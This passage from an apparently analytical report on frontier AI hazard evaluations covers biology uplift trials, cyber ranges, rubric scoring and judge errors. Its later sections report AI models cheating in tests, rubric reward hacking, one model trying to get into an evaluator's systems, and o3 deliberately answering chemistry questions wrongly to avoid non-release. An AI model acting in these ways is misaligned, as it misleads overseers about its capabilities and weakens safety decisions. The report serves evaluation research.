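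Time and cost can still distinguish models once every run succeeds. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models ran with their safeguards switched off and faced no human defenders, and a configuration error in the range gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. These results leave open how well the models would perform in real attacks, but AISI can keep tracking the fall in cost as a graded measure.

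Defenders may also get some time after the first success. Developers of closed models can monitor users and block them, which nobody can do once a model's weights are public. AISI calls the lag between closed models and downloadable ones of similar ability "preparation time". It estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Cyber ranges provide the weaker part of the evidence for this estimate because there are few of them. AISI also doesn't know whether downloadable models will repeat the jumps of April 2026 on the same schedule.

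## Whether partial progress toward harm means real risk

On a cyber range, evaluators can watch a model reach the end of a simulated attack. In biology they rarely get that far, since nobody will let a test run through to a working weapon. They have partial scores, and these show that the danger is growing only if an argument like this one holds:

1. The model can do some of the steps on a path to serious harm.
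2. A person, a tool or the next model can supply the missing steps.
3. Performance in the test carries over to the world.
4. So the risk has risen.

### Where the argument can fail

A model may earn partial credit for steps that an attacker could already manage without it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, uses the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs are the resources the actor can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, materials and equipment. AI adds nothing by supplying a rung that the actor already has. Evaluators can address this objection by comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't.

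The missing steps are a stronger objection to treating partial progress as real risk. They are often the most difficult, and some need things that no model can provide, such as restricted materials. People who can do the hardest step can usually do the easy ones too, so help with the easy ones is of little use to them. But some people can do a hard step and still need help with an easier one. A biologist, for example, may be excellent at lab work and know little about a particular organism. Tools are also filling some of the gaps. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that agents can now carry out some biological design work on their own, which opens it to more people and lets experts test far more designs. The next model may fill other gaps, though not the need for restricted materials.

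Test results can overstate or understate real-world risk. A plan that looks good on paper can fail in a laboratory. But people in a trial may also be slow to learn how to use the AI, and outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful, as an organiser of a large laboratory trial wrote for METR (2026). Evaluators could at least check the safe tasks they substitute for dangerous ones. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest that a substitute should first predict performance on similar tasks, explaining, for example, more than 25% of the variation. This is a low threshold, since it could leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

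Even if all this holds, risk may rise by much less than ability, because an attack also needs somebody who wants to carry it out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The two figures would be consistent if a quarter of today's risk came from people whose success grew fivefold and the rest of the risk stayed the same. A doubling would still justify substantial spending on safeguards.

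### The bottleneck view and the assistance view

People who accept the same partial score can disagree about how much risk it implies. Some take the bottleneck view that partial progress adds no real risk until AI can do the hardest step, while others take the assistance view that each step AI takes over means more people could finish the task.

Suppose some people each try to forge a rare postage stamp. They have to identify the right paper, mix a matching ink and engrave the printing plate by hand. An AI model raises everyone's chance of succeeding at each of the first two steps to 90%, but it can't engrave. Later, somebody invents an engraving machine that gives anyone at least a 50% chance at the last step.

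| Group | People | Chance at paper and at ink, without AI | Chance at engraving by hand | Expected forgeries without AI | With AI | With AI and the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 900 | 20% each | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.7 | 365 |
| Hobbyists | 90 | 50% each | 2% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 36 |
| Professional forgers | 10 | 90% each | 80% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Jewellers | 100 | 10% each | 80% | 0.8 | 65 | 65 |

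If there are no jewellers, AI raises the expected number of forgeries from 7.0 to 8.7. Novices become 20 times as likely to succeed, but all 900 of them together are still expected to produce less than one forgery, so the bottleneck view is roughly right. When the population includes jewellers, who can engrave but know nothing about stamps, AI raises the total from 7.8 to 73, and the assistance view is right. The model is the same in both cases and would get the same score for completing two steps out of three.

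The engraving machine shows a weakness in relying on the bottleneck view for warning. With the machine, the novices would produce about 18 forgeries without AI, but they produce 365 with it. AI's help with paper and ink was almost useless to them until the machine removed the bottleneck, so a developer who had ignored that help would have had no safeguards ready when it began to matter.

### Uplift over a baseline

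Uplift is the amount that AI adds to what people can do without it. Vaccaro and colleagues measure it as a ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}},$$

so a value of 1 means that AI made no difference. They recommend testing people with ordinary tools such as web search, people with AI, and AI alone. Testing the AI alone shows whether the people contribute anything or only pass on its answers.

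If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, $U$ is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has created a new ability, which calls for the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, however, an infinite $U$ could easily be due to chance. If none of six people succeeds unaided, the true unaided success rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

The ratio also leaves out how many people benefit. For the novice forgers, $U$ is 20, but the gain is less than one forgery. Evaluators therefore also need the difference in success rates and an estimate of how many such people there are. CSIS recommends separate comparisons for novices, experts, organisations and states, because each group can already complete different steps.

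The choice of baseline also affects how much uplift a measure shows. Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023. If it compared each model with the previous one instead, it could find only small increases even when the total increase since 2023 was large.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, who could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

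The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. The main measure, registered in advance, was completion of all three core tasks.

| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet only | With AI |
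|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% |

On the main measure, $U$ is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives good evidence against a fivefold increase, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern.

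Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. Each step except finishing the DNA task was reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group. The steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has normally passed the first four, so an early lead carries through to later steps. When the researchers modelled each task as a whole, they put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, which is fair evidence of some help.

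The two results conflict partly because only nine people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

AI may also have helped more with starting than with finishing. In the DNA task, people with AI requested materials sooner than people without it but requested the correct ones at a similar rate, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. A checkpoint for making a request would have recorded progress that brought them little closer to success.

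Hong and colleagues also misjudged which step of the trial would be hardest. They had expected cell culture to be difficult for beginners, because people usually learn its techniques from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Most people in both groups failed at assembling DNA. Much of the difficulty was in choosing the right materials, and newer specialised systems already make fewer errors in related work. If researchers can misjudge the hardest step in a procedure that many laboratories carry out, they may do worse with an attack that nobody has attempted.

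The same kind of help looks much stronger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI beat those without it on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four that had expert results. The models often did better alone than novices did with them. CSIS cites a UK study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. An odds ratio exaggerates the change in success rate when success is already common. If 5% succeed without AI, 4.7 times the odds means about 20% succeed with it. If 50% succeed without AI, the same odds ratio means 82% succeed with it, so $U$ is only 1.6.

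Knowledge tests resemble laboratory work even less. METR recounts that, before the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models now score nearly perfectly on most public multiple-choice tests in this field, and that it is hard to tell what this means for real attacks.

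The danger could be greater than the laboratory result suggests, however. The models date from mid-2025, participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. On the other hand, completing all three core tasks would not show that someone could do the whole job, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. The METR post also stresses that the trial covers only novices learning established techniques, and that trials of expert teams working on new designs would be much harder to run.

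### Rubric scores and critical failures

Developers also run planning trials, in which people write down how they would do the work but don't carry it out. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team described trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

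In later trials, biologists with PhDs tried to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus. The version used for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 has a 96-point rubric and 18 "critical-failure gates". Failing any one gate guarantees that the whole procedure fails. The table gives the average results for people using each model. Its last column is a rough calculation that assumes every gate has the same failure rate and that failures are independent.

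| Model | Days allowed | Rubric score | Critical failures out of 18 | Chance of no critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 0.001% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | – | 4.3 | 0.7% |

A protocol's rubric score measures how much of it is right, while the number of critical failures measures how far it is from working. In its first report on the Opus 4.5 trial, in November 2025, Anthropic said that people with the model scored 1.97 times as high as the internet-only group. That does not show they were twice as close to producing a virus, because their protocols still averaged 5.8 critical failures (later restated as 5.6), and Anthropic noted that even one would probably make a protocol unworkable.

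Nobody using Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol, so a pass-fail count would still have been zero. The two graded measures, rubric score and number of critical failures, can also diverge. Opus 4.6 users scored about the same as Opus 4 users on the rubric but made almost two fewer critical failures. Part of that reduction may come from the extra day Opus 4.6 users had.

Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 critical failures per protocol would be an important signal. In February 2026, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considered more representative of the bottlenecks people meet when turning a protocol into physical work. By the same rough calculation, about 0.6% of protocols would have no critical failures at an average of 4.5, and 15% would have none at an average of 1.8. The new threshold is therefore a better sign that working protocols are within reach, but a worse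 early warning. Two months after the change, Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which is below the old threshold but not the new one. A company can have good reasons for moving a threshold, but it would have been better to keep both, one for warning and one for action.

Writing a protocol with no critical failures would still be far from carrying it out. Anthropic notes that the laboratory work is difficult even for experts.

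In June 2026, Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 gave mixed results that depended on who used the model. Five non-expert teams planned catastrophic biological scenarios and reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In a harmless exercise on protecting crops from disease, six biologists each worked with a specialist in using AI. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists outperformed all three with plant-disease specialists. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but the teams took 16 hours. Anthropic considered this its strongest single signal that AI might replace scarce expertise.

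These generalists resemble the jewellers in the stamp example. They have advanced training in biology but lacked specialised knowledge, which AI appears to have supplied. The exercise was small and stopped at a written plan. It also had no group working without AI, so the time saved is only an estimate.

Anthropic's newer threshold covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet that threshold. Another Anthropic report, quoted by WDBO, describes the company's 2025 models as well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but calls the evidence for today's models "no longer certain".

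### Strong and weak evidence

Partial progress is strong evidence of risk when AI gives a real group of people something they lack and can't easily get elsewhere. The people in the test should resemble that group, and similar people without AI should do clearly worse. A gain at a known bottleneck is therefore much stronger evidence than the same number of points spread over easy steps. The evidence is strongest when people achieve that gain in physical work, where a mistake can end the attempt.

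The cell culture result meets some of these conditions. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. This evidence comes from real laboratory work, but it concerns a step that many novices could manage without AI.

A fall in critical failures is fairly strong evidence of real risk when the task, the time allowed and the people's skills stay the same, and much stronger evidence once some protocols have no critical failures left. Additional rubric points are weak evidence while critical failures remain. In one automated virology test, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, down from 0.81 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed regressions like this to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn rubric points, not to a loss of capability.

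A lack of full successes can also be weak evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, so trials should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. If 6.6% of people complete the work without AI, detecting a doubling with that reliability would take roughly 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as in the laboratory trial. Detecting an effect on steps that more people complete takes far fewer participants, so trials of a practical size will probably have to rely on partial progress for much of their evidence.

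## Grading errors and gaming of partial-credit scores

A partial score can be wrong because graders misjudge the work, because the model tries to raise its score instead of doing the task, or because assessors choose the scoring rule after seeing the results. Graders err in both directions. Gaming a test usually raises a model's score, while underperforming on purpose lowers it. Assessors can raise or lower the score, and a company that wants to launch a model has a reason to lower it.

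In a hazard assessment, a score that is too low usually does more harm than one that is too high. It may lead a developer to release a dangerous model, and nobody can undo an attack or recover stolen weights. If the score is too high, the developer may delay a release or buy safeguards it doesn't need yet, but it can reverse either decision later. If the expected damage from an unprotected dangerous model is 50 times the cost of the safeguards, the safeguards are worth having once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%.

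### How often model judges agree with people

Evaluators use model judges mainly because human grading is slow. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics, written with the papers' authors, divide the work into 8,316 requirements. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, while a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini did it for about $66.

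PaperBench tested its AI judge, o3-mini, against human grades for attempts to replicate five papers. The judge's F1 score was 0.83, compared with 1 for a perfect judge and 0.49 for random guessing. F1 falls when a judge credits requirements that the work doesn't meet or misses ones that it does. Replacing o3-mini with o1 raised the score to 0.84 but cost more than 12 times as much.

Newer judges often do better on narrower questions. In Koc, Washikar and colleagues' *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday computer tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with human graders on 89.9% of 278 decisions. Agreement was 86% in *iOSWorld* (2026), which tests agents on phones, and 96% in *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents follow written procedures. Human reviewers also disagree with one another. On 60 pieces of healthcare paperwork in *HealthAdminBench* (2026), they agreed with each other 93.3%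 of the time, the same rate at which they agreed with the judge.

These averages don't show which way a judge errs. In ShellBench, people overturned 20% of the judge's fails but only 6% of its passes, so a fail was much less reliable than a pass. The judge in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) erred only by failing tasks that people passed. It passed 15 of 80 tasks, and people passed those 15 and five more. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), by contrast, the most common disagreement was a judge giving full marks for a criterion that the agent had only partly met.

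The same model runs can also score higher or lower depending on whether the judge grades the whole run or each step. The main iOSWorld judge, which read whole runs, made 79 lenient errors and 69 strict ones. A second judge, which graded step by step, made 188 lenient errors and gave an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from people. Evaluators therefore have to measure whether their own judge tends to be too lenient or too strict on their own task.

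Random grading errors distort partial-credit scores less than pass-fail scores. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that an agent has met. On a perfect run with eight criteria, the average partial score is 97%, but the chance that the judge passes all eight is 78%. When Koc and colleagues had their judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

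### Typical grading faults

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed list of lenient grading errors in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to score well with one judge and collected 53,447 cases in which that judge credited a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or a loosely matching topic. A weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as a strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

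Graders can also credit an attempt as if it had succeeded. PaperBench has a cheaper version that grades only whether the code appears to implement what the paper describes. With the same harness, o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full test, which also checks whether the code runs and gives the right results. The two scores were only weakly related across attempts (a correlation of 0.48), so evaluators can't reliably estimate the full score by scaling down the cheaper one.

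Fluent, orderly work can persuade both human and model graders. Qin and colleagues asked people to rate an agent's progress from the log of its run. Runs that had passed the official test averaged 8.86 out of 10, and runs that had failed it averaged 7.88. Model judges also have trouble with long logs. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of programming agents, the judges agreed well with people on narrow checks but struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action from start to end.

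Rubrics deflate a score when they omit valid alternatives or require something irrelevant to the ability being measured. One ShellBench task is to find a restaurant that suits all the guests and name the files that support the choice. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because they didn't name the required files. The user had asked for those names, so the fails were correct, but anyone who treated the 29% pass rate as a measure of the ability to find the restaurant would badly underestimate it. If the task were dangerous, underestimating the ability would be a more serious error than overestimating it.

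### A checklist that allows for doubt

Qin and colleagues designed their method, Grounded Checklist Partial Credit, to reduce several of these faults. They freeze each checklist in advance and let the judge mark an item "abstain" when the log doesn't contain enough evidence for a yes or no. The score is the percentage of yes marks among the items marked yes or no. A run with five yes marks, one no and four abstentions scores 83%, but it would score 50% if abstentions counted as failures. Qin and colleagues therefore also report the share of items the judge could decide, which is 60% in this example.

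Counting abstentions as failures would have made the scores look more accurate, because the average gap between runs that passed the official test and runs that failed it would have grown from 0.34 to 0.45. Qin and colleagues rejected the change because missing evidence isn't evidence of failure. A hazard assessment has a further reason to reject it, because it would lower the score of any model whose log was incomplete. Qin and colleagues also flag any violated item separately, so a high average can't hide a fatal mistake.

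Three gradings of the same 116 runs agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.905). Switching to another company's model as judge changed the scores much more, with a rank correlation of only 0.615 between the two judges. Qin and colleagues also replaced the decisive evidence for 218 credited items with a plausible but wrong value. The judge withdrew credit for 78% of these items but still credited the rest.

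When people compared two runs of the same task, the checklist scores matched their preference 73% of the time, against 61% for a judge that gave one overall mark. The checklist also predicted official results better than the overall mark did, but the 95% interval for the difference just included zero. Even a careful checklist can only measure what the log records. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge abstained on 42% of items, and in 58 of 74 pairs of one successful and one failed run, both runs received the same score.

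### Models that work for the score

Agents sometimes pass a test by exploiting a loophole its designer overlooked. The UK institute AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. Asking the models could not replace monitoring, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

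How often agents cheat depends heavily on the test. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) planted opportunities to cheat in tasks that called for honest work, and nine agents cheated at overall rates from 11% to 78%. Reminding agents to do their own work often reduced cheating but did not end it. On more ordinary tasks, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports rates between 0.8% and 18.6% for four models tested in November 2026. A low rate on either test could mean that a model is honest or that it didn't find the opportunities to cheat.

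Cheating can make a score almost meaningless. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated runs with detected cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

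METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting a cheated run as a failure underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success overestimates a model that couldn't. Discarding cheated runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

In a cyber assessment, cheating may itself demonstrate a dangerous skill. AISI once gave a model a task that a configuration error had made impossible, and the model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from outside. Zero is the right score for that task, but it doesn't record the attempt to get into those systems, which is the more worrying result.

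A model could also fail on purpose. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, o3 deliberately answered some chemistry questions wrongly after reading that models scoring too well would not be released. Deliberate underperformance is worse for a hazard assessment than ordinary cheating because it lowers the score, and evaluators have no reason to investigate a low score. Weak elicitation lowers the score in the same way, so the score alone doesn't show which of the two occurred.

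Models that recognise a test can behave differently in it. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and warns that if later models misbehave less, they may only have learned to avoid detection. In CheatBench, however, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated no less often than the others. CheatBench didn't measure underperformance, so this result doesn't rule it out. Graded scores may help detect it, because a model that passes hard steps but fails easy ones, or does much worse than its predecessor, deserves a closer look.

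### Many small targets

Graded scores are easier to game than a single final check because they give credit for partial progress, which is also why they give early warning. A model trained on a pass-fail test gets no reward until it completes the task, so it has little to learn from. A checklist rewards the model for each item it appears to satisfy, so it can learn to fake items one at a time. Qin and colleagues warn against using their checklist as a training reward for this reason.

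Mahmoud and colleagues found that when they trained a model on medical questions with a weak judge, the share of newly earned credit that stronger judges unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. When they trained with a strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. But even with the strong judge, judges who compared the answers without a rubric preferred the model from before training, because the trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reported a similar result in medical consultations, where training raised coverage of the rubric's items by five points but lowered the appropriateness of the advice by 28.

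Graded scoring can also reveal violations in runs that passed. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined three models' successful runs on τ-bench's customer-service tasks. Depending on the model and type of task, 27% to 78% of these runs involved a violation, such as breaking company policy or giving the customer false information. Not every violation matters, though. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs with perfect scores, but a very common kind was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message.

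An agent that names the right date in the weather-station task after passing only one of ten checkpoints has either found a good shortcut or cheated. Someone has to read the run to find out which, and a pass-fail score would give them no reason to look. Many published cyber results lack this check. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), most published evaluations count a cheated pass as legitimate, and Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7 excluded cheated runs from its programming results but didn't apply the same audit to its cyber results.

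### Choosing the rule afterwards

Assessors can change a verdict without changing any grades if they can still choose the alarm level or how much each part of the test counts. Suppose a model earns 90%, 70%, 40% and 10% of the points on the four stages of a test. Its developer has promised new safeguards once the overall score reaches an alarm level, but hasn't set that level or the weight of each stage.

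| Weights for the four stages | Score | Alarm at 45% | Alarm at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (novices need most help early on) | 66% | Yes | Yes |
| Equal | 52.5% | Yes | No |
| First stage left out (every model passes it) | 40% | No | No |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (the later stages are harder) | 39% | No | No |

Each rule is defensible, so a developer in a hurry could choose any of the five combinations that raise no alarm, and a critic could choose any of the three that do.

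An assessor who tries several scoring rules can wrongly clear a model even when acting in good faith. Suppose a model should trigger the alarm, but measurement error creates a 10% chance that its score under any one rule falls below the alarm level. If the assessor tries five rules with independent errors, there is a 41% chance that at least one score falls below that level. Rules applied to the same runs share much of their error, so the real chance would be lower, though still above 10%.

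Changing the scoring criteria can also change rankings. When Koc and colleagues rescored the same submissions without the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information, the harness Codex moved from fourth place to first. Because scoring choices can affect results this much, it was valuable that METR already had a rule on cheating. Without it, someone at METR would have had to choose between 11 hours and more than 270 hours after seeing both results.

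### What the remedies cost

Checking the state of the environment guards against persuasive text and invented results. Starace and colleagues copied each submission to a fresh machine and reran its code, so an agent couldn't present typed-in numbers as results. The rerun needs its own graphics processor and can take up to 12 hours. Skipping the rerun and grading only the code cuts the cost of grading by about 85%, but gives the less reliable score described above.

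Hiding the grading criteria makes it harder for an agent to tailor its work to the grader, and PaperBench does not show agents its rubrics. But an agent may then lose marks for omitting something it had no reason to include, which makes its score too low. Hidden tests may also catch less cheating than evaluators hope. In Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming tasks that are easy to cheat on, hidden tests caught very little that a model judge had missed.

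Clear rules make comparisons fairer. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, recommends stating them in the prompt. But Phan and colleagues point out that explicit prohibitions may make agents look more honest than they are in ordinary use, where people don't state most of their expectations.

Expert audits catch faults that automatic checks miss, but they take a lot of time. AISI reads transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and says the extra work slows it down. Spot checks are quicker but easily miss rare behaviour. If a model cheats in 2% of its runs, an auditor who reads 30 at random has about a 55% chance of seeing no cheating. CAISI therefore suggests that evaluators use AI tools to search the transcripts, though those tools also make grading errors.

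Grading the same work repeatedly reduces random error but costs more. In SkillForgeBench, two runs of the same judge disagreed about as often as the judge and a person did, so some of the disagreement between judge and person was probably chance. Repeating can't remove errors that a judge makes every time. A second judge from another company helps more, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses one to measure how many criteria the first judge credits wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues found that weak and strong judges fail in similar ways, which suggests that even two judges will share some mistakes.

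Setting the rules in advance costs little, but it can lock in a bad rule. If that happens, evaluators can publish the original result and report any correction separately. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of cheating on impossible programming tasks, registered its plan for 600 runs and excluded none of them. The study later added two models, but labelled their results exploratory and kept them out of the planned tests.
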